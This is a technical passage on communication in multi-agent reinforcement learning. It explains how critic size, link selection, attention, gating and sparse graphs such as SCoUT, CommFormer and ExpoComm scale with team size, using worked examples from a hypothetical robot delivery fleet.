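2. Its first layer multiplies each of them by h weights, so it has N(o + a)h weights.
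3. There are N critics, so the first layers together have N²(o + a)h weights.

Each later layer has h² weights, regardless of team size. If o + a = 64 and h = 64, the critics' first layers have about 410,000 weights in total for 10 agents, 41 million for 100, and 4.1 billion for 1,000. The total grows even faster if each observation lists the positions of all teammates, as in many benchmark tasks, because o then also grows with N.

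Total critic size grows with the square of the number of agents because each agent has its own critic. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) uses a single shared critic for the team's reward, and its size grows only in proportion to the team. This method trained faster than MADDPG in every comparison. A delivery fleet with one common reward could also use a shared critic, whose first layer would have about 410,000 weights for 100 robots. Separate critics make sense when agents have different rewards, as in competitive games.

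Even a single critic becomes harder to train as the team grows. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a critic based on all agents' histories needs an internal representation that grows linearly with the team at best and exponentially at worst. The learning signal can also become noisier. Robot 12 may take the same action in the same situation twice and get two very different scores because the other 99 robots chose differently. Critics that see only one agent's history give steadier signals, but the values they learn to predict keep changing. *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (2026) cites the growth in network size, memory and estimation difficulty as reasons to use a distributed controller.

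### What researchers measured

Gogineni, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability Bottlenecks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, timed MADDPG and two related algorithms on a predator-prey game with 3 to 48 agents. The time spent choosing actions was small and grew linearly with the number of agents. The share of training time spent updating the networks grew from about 35% to about 90%.

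Collecting past experience from the agents' replay buffers took 61% of the update time on average. Each agent reads a batch of records from every agent's buffer, so the number of reads grows with the square of the number of agents. With a batch of 1,024 records, three agents read 9,216 records per update and 48 agents read about 2.4 million. The processor also worked less efficiently in larger teams because it waited for data from main memory more often.

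Jensen and Goppelsroeder identify the matrix multiplications in the critics as the bottleneck of MADDPG. Gogineni and colleagues' timings suggest that, up to 48 agents, moving the data takes longer than these multiplications. They found that the time per iteration to train the critic network rose by at most 27% when the number of agents doubled, whereas quadratic growth would have quadrupled it.

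Both costs shrink if each critic takes input from only a few agents. Jensen and Goppelsroeder limited each critic to the k nearest agents. Their method still computes the distance between every pair of agents, which grows quadratically, but for 100 robots that is only 4,950 short calculations. In their timings, it ran faster than MADDPG in larger teams, and the gap widened beyond 45 agents. Comparing methods only by the power of N in their formulas can therefore mislead, since two quadratic methods can differ greatly in running time.

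Communication methods that learn which links to use have run into practical limits at around 100 agents. Li and colleagues compared several methods in teams of 20 to 100 agents and excluded any run that needed more than 40 gigabytes of graphics memory. They don't name the excluded method, but the only one missing from their infrastructure maintenance tests without another explanation is CommFormer, which learns a communication graph for the whole team.

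Vora and colleagues also tested CommFormer in a simulated battle between two equal teams, planning to train each method for four million steps. After six days, roughly four times as long as their own method, SCoUT, had taken, CommFormer had completed about 50% of its steps with 81 agents a side and about 35% with 100. At that pace, the full runs would have taken about 12 and 17 days. The larger run would therefore have taken about 1.4 times as long, compared with 1.2 times if training time grew linearly with the number of agents and 1.5 times if it grew quadratically. Two rounded percentages aren't enough to tell which is right, and the time also includes simulating the battle.

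These results provide little evidence about all-to-all communication itself. Li and colleagues trained CommNet, an all-to-all method, with 100 agents. SCoUT, which teaches agents when to send messages and to whom, also computes an affinity for every pair of agents during training, and it still finished in about a day and a half. CommFormer's difficulties come from how it learns its graph, so they are evidence about the resources needed to choose links.

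### Choosing which links to keep

Each of the N(N − 1) possible links between N agents can be on or off, so there are 2 to the power N(N − 1) possible directed graphs. Three agents have 64 possible graphs, five have about a million, and ten have about 10²⁷. For 100 agents, the number has 2,981 digits.

Even with a limit on the number of messages, there are too many possible communication graphs to search. If each of 100 robots may send to one teammate or to nobody, each robot has 100 options, and the team has 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible graphs. The best graph may also change at every step as the robots move.

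No method checks every possible combination of links. Some learning algorithms decide on each link separately, which reduces the task to 9,900 yes-or-no choices for 100 robots. But the choices affect one another. For example, a message from robot 12 about a closed street is worthless if robot 40 has already reported the closure. Vora and colleagues point out that it is hard to isolate the effect of a single message on later rewards. When the whole fleet receives one reward, the algorithm has to work out which of up to 9,900 messages helped to produce it, and the reward also depends on 100 actions and on chance.

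All-to-all communication avoids this difficulty because agents don't have to choose which links to use. For a team of ten robots in one warehouse, the broadcasts need only about 0.2 Mbit/s, so learning to select links would save very little traffic. The case for selection is stronger when the team is large, when every copy of a message adds to the traffic, or when the agents are too far apart to reach each other directly.

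## Learning when to send and whom to hear

Supporters of learned selection argue that the usefulness of a message changes from moment to moment, so agents should learn from their rewards when to send and whom to listen to. Suppose robot 12 crosses the narrow footbridge once an hour. For about ten seconds around the crossing, or 100 of the hour's 36,000 steps, it needs to know what robot 40 is doing. For the rest of the hour, robot 40's messages are of little use to it, and another robot's messages may matter instead.

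### How attention weighs messages

*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) uses attention to let each receiver pick out the messages that matter to it. Each agent broadcasts a value, which holds the message's content, and a signature, which serves as the key and indicates which agents the content might concern. The receiver's query represents what it currently needs. Learned layers, trained only on the reward, produce all three vectors.

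A message scores high when its signature points the same way as the receiver's query. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With query q, signatures kⱼ of length d and values vⱼ, the weights and the combined message c are

wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(q · kₗ / √d), and c = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ.

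Suppose robot 12 is approaching the bridge with the query (2, 0, 2, 0) and receives three messages.

| Sender | Signature | Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 40, starting across the bridge | (2, 1, 2, 0) | (10, 2) | 8/2 = 4 | 0.936 |
| Robot 7, two streets away | (1, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 8) | 2/2 = 1 | 0.047 |
| Robot 88, at the depot | (0, 3, 0, 1) | (2, −4) | 0/2 = 0 | 0.017 |

The combined message is about (9.4, 2.2), close to robot 40's value, whereas CommNet's plain average would be (4, 2). Once robot 12 has crossed and heads for the depot, its query changes, so the same three messages would get different weights.

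Das and colleagues saw this in a game where four agents searched a picture for coloured shapes. When agent 2 passed a blue shape, agent 4, whose target was blue, began to give weight to agent 2's messages, and it later reached the shape. Attention helped little or not at all when the agents' needs were alike. When all four looked for red on the larger map, TarMAC and plain averaging of messages both succeeded in 89.5% of runs. Attention also gained nothing in Vanneste and colleagues' counting game, where every message mattered equally. When the agents had different targets, TarMAC succeeded in 85.8% of runs and averaging in 82.4%, a small gap given standard errors above two points.

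The gain was larger on the harder road-junction map, with up to 20 cars. Cars without communication succeeded in 74.1% of runs, CommNet cars in 78.9%, and TarMAC cars in 84.6%. With two rounds of messages per step, TarMAC's success rate rose to 97.1%.

### A weight near zero saves no bandwidth

Das and colleagues used signatures of 16 numbers and values of 32, so a message takes 1,536 bits. Robot 12 needs robot 88's signature to compute the message's weight, and the value arrives with the signature. Robot 88 has therefore already used the airtime when robot 12 gives its message a weight of 0.017. At ten steps a second, 100 robots would broadcast about 1.5 Mbit/s whatever the weights were.

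In the TarMAC paper's method section, every agent broadcasts both parts of its message and every receiver does the weighting, so Zhu and colleagues class TarMAC as full communication. Researchers often misread the method. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, describes TarMAC as sending messages to specific teammates instead of broadcasting to everyone. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says targeted attention spares agents from processing all incoming messages. The original paper's introduction encourages the mistake by contrasting TarMAC with broadcasting and describing agents as selecting whom to address.

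TarMAC's attention weights can be close to zero but never exactly zero. Das and colleagues warn that it therefore suits competitive games poorly, since some of an agent's state always leaks to its opponents. To keep a message off the network, an agent has to make that decision before the message is sent.

### Deciding before the message goes out

*Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) presents ATOC, a method in which agents form temporary groups. Every 15 steps, each agent uses its own hidden state to decide whether to start a group. An agent that starts one, called the initiator, picks up to a fixed number of the agents it can see. It prefers agents that no other initiator has picked and, among those, the nearest. For the next 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds in the delivery fleet, a bidirectional LSTM like BiCNet's merges the members' hidden states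 and returns a combined vector to each member. An agent that belongs to two groups carries information from one to the other.

The training signal comes from a critic. It scores the actions that the group's members chose with communication and the actions they would have chosen without it. If the group is G, the benefit is

ΔQ = average over j in G of [Q(oⱼ, aⱼ) − Q(oⱼ, āⱼ)],

where oⱼ is agent j's observation, aⱼ its action with communication and āⱼ its action without. After each episode the algorithm rescales these differences to run from 0 to 1 and trains a classifier to predict them. This makes the signal relative: the best group in an episode gets 1 and the worst gets 0, even if communication harmed every group or helped them all.

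Jiang and Lu tested ATOC with 50 agents that had to cover 50 landmarks, each seeing only its three nearest teammates. ATOC agents occupied 92% of the landmarks, compared with 22% for agents that never communicated and 12% for CommNet agents. Jiang and Lu attribute CommNet doing worse than no communication to useless information from distant agents. The same ATOC network still occupied 89% with 100 agents and 100 landmarks, without retraining. Switching off communication in the trained 50-agent team cut occupancy to 40%, so the agents were relying on their messages.

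Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added a simpler decision to CommNet. In their network, IC3Net, each agent has a gate that uses its hidden state to choose whether to broadcast to everyone at the next step or send nothing. The REINFORCE algorithm trains the gate by sampling one of these options and making it more likely if high rewards follow. Each agent learns from its own reward, so the method also works when agents' interests conflict. When Singh and colleagues trained the prey in a hunting game along with the predators, it learned to stay silent because its messages helped the predators find it. In a competitive version, where sharing the prey lowered each predator's reward, predators stopped sending once they had reached it.

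On a 20 × 20 grid with a limit of 80 steps, ten IC3Net predators finished in 52.4 steps on average, compared with 76.5 for CommNet. The two networks also differ in their rewards, and the gate can't explain every gain. In the road junction task, Singh and colleagues fixed the gate so that every car always sent messages. IC3Net still succeeded in 89.3% of runs on the medium map, compared with 54.3% for CommNet. The researchers credit this gain to IC3Net's individual rewards.

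*Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) introduces SchedNet, a method designed for radio channels, where simultaneous transmissions collide. Each agent computes an importance weight from its own observation, and only the k agents with the highest weights broadcast in each step. Kim and colleagues explain that wifi's listen-before-sending rule can make this selection without a central scheduler. The agents learn to set their weights from a centralised critic, which estimates the team's future reward from the full state and all the weights. Because the weights are continuous, the algorithm can calculate which small change in each one would raise the estimate, without trying every set of speakers.

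SchedNet was tested in a hunt with four agents, only one of which could speak at each step. One agent had a 5 × 5 view and the others 3 × 3. Over a sample of 25 steps, the agent with the wider view spoke 14 times and the others three or four times each. SchedNet performed 43% better than taking turns in this task and 32% better in a two-agent navigation task, though letting every agent speak still worked best. Choosing the speaker at random, with higher-weighted agents more likely to be picked, did about as well in the hunt as taking turns. The evidence for a hard limit on speakers therefore comes from teams of only two and four agents.

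*Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020) introduced I2C, a method in which the receiver decides whom to ask for information. For each teammate an agent can see, a small network uses the agent's own observation and the teammate's identity to predict whether that teammate is worth asking. If so, the agent sends a one-number request, and the teammate replies with its encoded observation.

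The prediction network learns from a test of how much the teammate's action changes the agent's own policy. A centralised critic provides two probability distributions over agent i's actions. One takes every teammate's action into account, and the other leaves out agent j's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, gives the size of the change:

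I = Σₐ P(a | all teammates' actions) ln [P(a | all teammates' actions) / P(a | all except j's)].

Suppose robot 12 should wait with probability 0.9 and go with probability 0.1 if it knows that robot 40 is crossing the bridge, and should do each with probability 0.5 if it doesn't. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If knowing robot 88's action changes the probabilities only to 0.52 and 0.48, the divergence is about 0.0008. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm labels robot 40 as worth asking and robot 88 as not worth asking, and the prediction network learns to predict these labels from local observations.

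Ding and colleagues tested I2C with seven agents that had to cover seven landmarks. I2C agents covered 6.13 on average, agents that asked every visible teammate 4.69, agents that asked at random 4.79, and agents without communication 4.25. The first three versions differed only in whom the agents asked, so here selection improved performance as well as saving messages. I2C's lead over TarMAC and IC3Net is less informative, because both covered fewer than one landmark, which suggests that they failed to learn this task at all.

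I2C needs a fast network because the request and the reply must both arrive before the environment advances to its next step, as Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If each took the 50 milliseconds that Gielis and colleagues give as 4G's access delay, the exchange would use up a delivery robot's whole step.

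### SCoUT: groups that last ten steps

SCoUT, which Vora and colleagues published in March 2026, brings together groups, gates and attention. At each step, an agent chooses an action, whether to send a message, and which single agent should receive it. In communication-graph terms, its budget K is 1. The message arrives one step later in the recipient's mailbox, a vector that combines everything sent to that agent. The mailbox uses attention, with the recipient's own message vector as the query, but only over the few messages addressed to that agent.

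Learning to pick one recipient out of 100 by trial and error is slow, so during training the algorithm tilts the choice towards agents in the same group. It re-forms the groups every ten steps. Each group has a prototype, a learned vector, and each agent's membership in the group depends on how closely the agent's own descriptor vector matches that prototype. Random noise in the memberships lets the algorithm explore. Memberships are soft, meaning that an agent can belong partly to several groups. The affinity between agents i and j is

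Gᵢⱼ = Σ_g Yᵢg Yⱼg,

where Yᵢg is agent i's share in group g. Take two groups and three robots with shares A (0.9, 0.1), B (0.8, 0.2) and C (0.1, 0.9). The affinity of A and B is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and that of A and C is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

The algorithm adds the logarithm of the affinity to A's score for each possible recipient before the softmax. This multiplies each recipient's chance by the affinity and rescales the chances to sum to 1. If A's network scores B and C equally, A now picks B about 80% of the time and C about 20%. A strong enough preference for C can still overcome the bias.

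Two signals train the grouping. One compares the critic's predicted values under the current grouping with its predictions after the groups' scores are randomly shuffled. The other rewards affinity between agents that a separate critic predicts will benefit from communicating. A further term discourages very uneven groups. The main critic predicts one value per group and gives each agent a mixture of these values weighted by its share in each group, so 100 pursuers in 20 groups need 20 outputs instead of 100.

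SCoUT assigns credit to a single message by removing it from the recipient's mailbox and measuring how the predicted future reward changes. Suppose robot 7 receives messages from robots 12, 40 and 88, and the communication critic predicts a future reward of 8.0 with all three. When the algorithm removes robot 12's message and recomputes the attention over the other two, the prediction falls to 6.5, so robot 12's decision to send gets a credit of 1.5. If removing robot 88's message raises the prediction to 8.2, robot 88 gets a credit of −0.2. To judge the choice of recipient, the algorithm compares the predicted benefit of sending to that recipient with the average over all possible recipients.

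This method of removing one message at a time assigns credit wrongly when messages overlap. If robots 12 and 40 both report the same closed street to robot 7 and no other robot writes, removing either message leaves the mailbox unchanged, so both robots get zero credit for a warning that may have been vital. Vora and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### The Pursuit experiments

Vora and colleagues tested which parts of SCoUT matter in Pursuit, a game where pursuers surround randomly moving evaders on a grid. Each pursuer sees a 7 × 7 patch around itself. Catching an evader takes four pursuers in open space, three against a wall and two in a corner. Pursuers earn a reward only when they help catch an evader. Games ranged from 20 pursuers and 8 evaders to 100 pursuers and 40 evaders, and Vora and colleagues trained each method separately at every size. The table gives the average percentage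 of evaders caught within 500 steps over 20 test runs.

| Pursuers | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoUT | 94 | 93 | 89 | 90 | 88 |
| Without message-removal credit | 72 | 18 | 28 | 29 | 58 |
| Without groups | 57 | 10 | 14 | 37 | 41 |
| Li and colleagues' preset graph | 86 | 58 | 62 | 72 | 69 |

Full SCoUT caught half the evaders in every run at every size, usually within 70 to 143 steps. It caught all of them in 70% of runs with 20 pursuers, 50% with 40, and at most 5% with 60 or more.

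The results without message-removal credit are strong evidence that this part of the method helps. When agents instead learned when to send from an ordinary estimate of how well things went afterwards, the catch rate fell by 30 to 75 percentage points in teams of 40 or more. The scores also varied widely between test runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points for 100 pursuers.

The result for groups is harder to interpret because removing groups also removed the group-based critic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of steering messages from the effect of better value estimates. Vora and colleagues also didn't test pursuers that send nothing, a comparison that would show how much of the 88% depends on communication.

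With 100 pursuers, 39.7% of messages stayed within a group, compared with the 5% expected by chance. With 20 pursuers, 29.7% did, only slightly above the 25% expected by chance. Most messages crossed between groups at every size, so the bias encourages communication within groups but does not enforce it. The number of groups mattered little in Pursuit, where several settings scored close to the best one in a test with 40 pursuers, but having too few groups hurt performance badly in the game Battle.

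### Gates that always send or never send

Critics of learned gates say training often pushes them to one extreme. In the cooperative hunting game, IC3Net's gates stayed open almost all the time, and Singh and colleagues advise fixing them open in such tasks to speed up training. Delivery by a fleet with a shared reward is also cooperative, so gates might not reduce communication there.

Vijay and colleagues counted the messages agents send in a small game. One of five agents learns which of 20 actions earns a reward and has to tell the others, which takes only one broadcast. With IC3Net, the informed agent sent 64 messages out of a possible 76. The other four agents had nothing to tell but sent an average of 46 each.

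Penalising agents for each message can stop them communicating altogether. Early in training, their messages are noise, so they learn to avoid the penalty by closing the gates that control sending. With no messages to learn from, they never find out what a useful one would look like.

To remedy this, Vijay and colleagues penalise messages in only half of the training episodes and tell the agents which kind of episode they are in. In episodes without the penalty, the gates can stay open and the messages can acquire a meaning. Agents also reuse the last message they received when no new one arrives. With these changes, the secret-holder sent 6.5 messages on average and the other agents sent none. The receivers' reward was 17.1 out of 20, against 17.9 for agents that always sent, a difference well within the variation between runs. A second training method cut the secret-holder's messages to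 3.4, but the receivers' reward fell to 12.7.

Vijay and colleagues found that a random gate could cut traffic as much as ETC-Net, an earlier gating method, so lower traffic doesn't prove that agents have learned when to send.

Kaman blames the instability on REINFORCE and replaces the trained gate with a rule. Each agent holds a belief, a probability distribution over eight learned categories, and sends to a teammate only when their beliefs differ by more than a threshold. On a 20 × 20 hunting grid, the rule succeeded in 42% of runs with the best of four thresholds, compared with 31% for IC3Net, while on a 10 × 10 grid IC3Net did slightly better. These results only weakly support the rule. Kaman's IC3Net took 75.3 steps on the large grid, while Singh and colleagues' took 52.4 with the same number of predators. At a threshold of 0.1, the rule's sending rate also fluctuated more than IC3Net's.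 An agent can compare beliefs only if it already has its teammate's, so each agent has to send eight numbers before the rule can reduce communication.

### Limiting the total load

When each agent sets its own gate, nobody controls how much the team sends. If a sudden storm blocks streets all over the city, every robot has news, every gate opens, and the channel is busiest when the messages matter most. The worst case differs a good deal between methods. For ATOC and I2C, the table assumes that each of 100 robots communicates with three visible teammates, that every message is sent separately, and that ATOC's initiators merge the messages.

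| Method | Who decides | Most transmissions in one step |
|---|---|---|
| TarMAC | Nobody | 100 broadcasts, in every step |
| IC3Net | Each sender | 100 broadcasts |
| ATOC | Each initiator | 600 messages |
| I2C | Each receiver | 300 short requests and 300 replies |
| SchedNet, k = 10 | The whole team's weights | 10 broadcasts |
| SCoUT | Each sender | 100 messages, to one recipient each |

On a shared radio channel, ATOC and I2C could therefore transmit more often than a team that always broadcasts when many agents need help at once, though they send less when few do. Penalties such as Vijay and colleagues' lower the average load but don't cap it. SchedNet does cap it, but k must be chosen in advance, so if k is ten and eleven agents have urgent warnings, one has to wait.

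How much SCoUT reduces traffic depends on the network. Where each copy of a message uses extra bandwidth, sending to one recipient cuts the maximum from 9,900 copies to 100. On a shared radio channel, agents reduce traffic only by not sending. SCoUT's training does not penalise sending, and a message that changes nothing earns zero credit, so the agent has little reason to stop sending it. Vora and colleagues list explicit communication budgets as future work.

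### What SCoUT still centralises

Both of SCoUT's critics take the global state as input, and the algorithm compares the descriptors of all agents to form groups. Someone who wants to avoid pooling observations could object that SCoUT only moves the pooling into training. Vora and colleagues reply that they discard the critics and groups before execution, after which each agent runs its own policy. As with any centralised critic, this helps only if the agents finish learning before deployment. Other methods learn from less centralised data. IC3Net's gate needs only individual rewards, and ATOC's critic evaluates one agent's observation and action at a time.

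SCoUT's choice of recipient has a different limitation, because the policy network has one output for each agent in the team. This takes little memory, since 100 outputs from a hidden layer of 64 numbers need only 6,400 weights. But a network trained for 100 robots has no output for a 101st, so the company would have to add one and retrain whenever the fleet grew. ATOC's agents choose among whichever teammates they can see, so the same network could move from 50 agents to 100.

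The numbered outputs also make it unclear how a pursuer finds the right recipient. Its view shows which cells other pursuers occupy, but not which pursuer is in each cell. After training, when the groups are gone, it can't tell from its view alone which output corresponds to the teammate beside it.

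## Choosing a sparse communication graph for the whole team

Suppose each of eight robots may send one message per step. If every robot messages the teammate that matters most to it, the team may split into four pairs, and information never passes between pairs. If the robots form a circle and each messages the next one, information reaches everyone, but this takes seven steps. Another pattern, described below, also uses eight messages per step but needs only three steps.

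A robot that chooses its own recipient can't tell which of these patterns the team has formed. Some researchers therefore prefer to design or learn the communication graph for the whole team.

### How a graph neural network relays information

Many of these methods use a graph neural network, whose layers pass vectors along the links of a graph. In each layer, an agent gathers its neighbours' vectors and then transforms the total with learned weights. Niu, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming*, write a common form of the layer as

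h′ᵢ = σ( Σⱼ W hⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ) ).

The sum runs over agent i's neighbours and often i itself. W is a weight matrix that all agents share, dᵢ is the number of i's neighbours, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The division stops agents with many neighbours from dominating the sum.

One layer moves information one hop. The street of five robots, A to E, shows what several layers do. Each layer replaces a robot's number with the average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers. A starts with 12 and the others with 0.

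| After layer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.17 | 3.22 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.69 | 2.98 | 1.74 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Information from A reaches E after four layers, but less than 2% of the original number remains. Training can find weights that preserve more of the signal, though each robot still has to fit everything it has received into one vector.

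Extra layers let an agent use information from farther away only if the agents exchange messages again before each layer. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues distinguish this multi-round communication from a single-round version, in which agents send messages once and then run all the layers themselves on what they have received. In the single-round version, an agent learns nothing from beyond its direct neighbours, and its estimate of a teammate may differ from the teammate's own. Four rounds on the street take 32 messages, compared with 20 for all-to-all communication among five robots.

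### G2ANet and MAGIC: pruning a complete graph

Early methods started with every link in place and learned which ones to cut. *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces G2ANet, which uses attention in two stages. It first decides whether to keep each link, then weights the messages. The first stage is needed because softmax weights, like TarMAC's, are never exactly zero, so on their own they leave every agent connected to every other.

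For agent i, a bidirectional LSTM reads i's hidden state paired with each teammate's in turn, and produces a 0 or a 1 for each pair. Because the LSTM reads the list from both ends, its decision about robot 40 can depend on robot 88. A sampling method called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores for 0 and 1 and picks the higher, while a smooth approximation lets error signals pass back through the choice. Ordinary attention then weights the links that remain, and agent i receives

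xᵢ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ hⱼ,

where Hᵢⱼ is the 0 or 1 and Sᵢⱼ is the attention weight.

Liu and colleagues tested the method at road junctions where cars could see only their own positions. With 20 cars, it succeeded in 82.3% of runs, compared with 70.9% for IC3Net and 6.5% for CommNet. With five cars, its lead over IC3Net was smaller (99.7% against 93.2%). CommNet's score seems to depend heavily on the set-up, since Niu and colleagues got 66.7% from it on a 20-car map.

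MAGIC replaces the LSTM with a Scheduler, which builds a new directed graph for each round of messages. A Message Processor then multiplies each attention score by 1 if the link is in the graph and 0 if it isn't. This makes the link choice part of the calculation that produces the action, so the same reward signal trains both components. MAGIC also trains faster than G2ANet's communication version, which took twice as long with three agents and four times as long with ten.

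The best evidence for the Scheduler comes from simulated football, where three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper and were rewarded only for scoring. MAGIC scored in 98.2% of attempts with the Scheduler and 91.0% without it. Each attacker could see the whole pitch, so cutting links can't have deprived it of any information about the game. Cutting them may have helped by giving each attacker fewer messages to sort through.

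MAGIC gives much weaker evidence that a team can manage with few links. In a three-agent hunt, its graph had a density of 0.644, compared with 0.667 for CommNet, which uses all the links between different agents. A density of 1 would mean that every agent is linked to every agent, including itself. Niu and colleagues report that MAGIC communicates 27.4% more efficiently than the average baseline, but they measure efficiency as the gain in performance divided by density, and most of MAGIC's advantage over CommNet on this measure comes from the gain. At the road junctions they switched the Scheduler off and let every car hear every other, so the 98.0% success rate with 20 cars, the highest in their comparison, is a result for all-to-all communication.

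Both methods also compute the graph from every agent's hidden state, so Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues class them as needing a proxy during execution. In the delivery fleet, all 100 robots would have to upload their vectors at every step before the proxy could compute the graph, so cutting links would save no uploads. Neither method was tested with more than 20 agents.

### CommFormer: a learned graph that stays fixed

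A team avoids these uploads if it fixes the graph before execution. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) does this with CommFormer, which learns an N × N table of scores, one for each possible link, along with the agents' networks. The designer sets the sparsity S, the fraction of links to keep, and each agent gets k = S × N links. With ten agents and S = 0.4, each agent has four.

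Training alternates between two updates:

1. The algorithm adds random noise to the scores, keeps the k highest in each agent's row, and improves the agents' networks on games played with that graph.
2. It then holds the networks still and adjusts the scores on a separate set of games.

Ideally the networks would finish learning before each change to the graph, but that would require a full training run every time. CommFormer instead alternates between small updates to the networks and small updates to the graph. During execution, it drops the noise used in training and keeps the highest-scoring links, so the graph stays fixed. Each agent gives missing links an attention score of minus infinity, which makes their weight exactly zero.

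Hu and colleagues compared a graph with S = 0.4, which removes 60% of the links, against a fully connected version of the same network in 14 StarCraft II battles. The sparse version matched the full one in ten of them. In the other four, its win rate was 3 to 12.5 percentage points lower, with the largest loss in a battle of eight units against nine (87.5% versus 100%). The sparse version's win rate was 96.9% in a battle of 27 units against 30.

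However, if the team keeps a fixed fraction of the links, their number still grows with the square of the team size. At S = 0.4, 100 robots would have 40 links each, or 4,000 in total. Hu and colleagues found that one link per agent was enough for a 100% win rate in an easy battle, but that harder battles with more agents needed a larger S. Training time also grew quickly, and the runs with 81 and 100 agents a side took six days.

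A learned table assigns each link to a particular pair of agents. If CommFormer links robots 12 and 40 because they often shared a footbridge in training, they stay linked even on days when they work at opposite ends of the city. Robot 12 can use attention to ignore robot 40's message, but it can't receive messages from robots that the table doesn't link to it. The table also has no row for a robot added to a team of 100, so it can't give that robot any links.

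Hu and colleagues argue for learning the graph because graphs chosen by hand are unreliable. They generated fixed graphs from different random seeds, as a stand-in for different designers, and the win rates varied widely. This is good evidence against using a fixed random graph, but a designer can do better by choosing a pattern with a known, short path between every pair of agents.

### ExpoComm: powers of two around a ring

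Li and colleagues' ExpoComm (2025) uses a sparse communication graph for the whole team. They argue that finding each agent's useful partners gets harder as the team grows, so it is better to choose a graph that spreads everyone's information quickly with little communication. They borrowed the graph's pattern from distributed training, where many machines each hold a copy of a neural network and must keep the copies in sync.

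The agents are placed on a ring in an arbitrary order, regardless of their locations. In the static version, each agent sends at every step to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead, up to the largest power of two below the team size. In the one-peer version, each agent sends to only one of these agents per step, cycling through them in order.

With eight agents, numbered 0 to 7, the jumps are 1, 2 and 4. Suppose agent 0 has some news:

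| After step | One-peer: jump used | One-peer: who has the news | Static: who has the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 7 |

In the one-peer version, the number of informed agents doubles at each step. The static version informs some agents sooner but takes just as long to reach the last one, agent 7, and sends 24 messages per step instead of 8.

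*Cayley Graph Optimization for Scalable Multi-Agent Communication Topologies* (2026) explains the pattern by writing each distance around the ring in binary, as a sum of distinct powers of two. A message can cover that distance with one jump for each power in the sum. A message from agent 0 needs three jumps to reach agent 7, which is 4 + 2 + 1 places ahead, and two to reach agent 5, which is 4 + 1 places ahead. The message can start at any step, because any three consecutive steps use each jump length once.

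The number of jumps grows very slowly with the team:

| Agents | Jumps | Static links | One-peer links per step | All-to-all links | Steps for one-peer news to reach all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 (1 to 4) | 24 | 8 | 56 | 3 |
| 100 | 7 (1 to 64) | 700 | 100 | 9,900 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 (1 to 512) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 10 |

These figures come from counting the jumps. The formula printed in the paper, N × ⌊log₂(N − 1)⌋, counts one jump too few, so it gives 600 static links for 100 agents. The printed rule for the one-peer version also leaves out one jump. With eight agents, it would alternate between jumps of 1 and 2 and never use 4, so information starting with a jump of 1 would need five steps to reach everyone.

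The one-peer pattern also mixes information evenly when the team size is a power of two. Suppose agent 0 starts with the number 8, the other seven agents start with 0, and at each step every agent averages its own number with the one it receives. Agents 0 and 1 have 4 after one step, agents 0 to 3 have 2 after two, and all eight have 1, the exact team average, after three. *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training* (2021) proves that this holds for every such team size. With 100 agents the mixture is slightly uneven. The seven jumps can add up to as much as 127, so an agent's own information and that of the 27 agents nearest behind it on the ring reach it by two routes and count double.

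### Memory and extra training signals

An agent in the one-peer version receives one message per step, so it needs seven steps to hear from a team of 100. To save memory, each ExpoComm agent keeps a running message rather than storing every message from those steps. The running message is a vector that a neural network updates as new messages arrive. The one-peer version uses a recurrent network and the static version uses attention. Each agent sends its updated vector to others and uses it to choose an action.

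The team's reward is a weak signal of what this vector should hold, since a useful fact may pass through several agents before anyone acts on it. Li and colleagues therefore add a second, auxiliary loss with a tenth of the main loss's weight. If the full state of the environment is available during training, a small extra network predicts that state from a single agent's message, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. They discard this network after training.

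If no compact description of the state is available, they use contrastive learning, which trains messages from different agents at the same moment to be alike and messages from distant moments to differ. For agents i and j at one moment the loss is

−log [ exp(mᵢ · mⱼ / τ) / Σₘ exp(mᵢ · m / τ) ],

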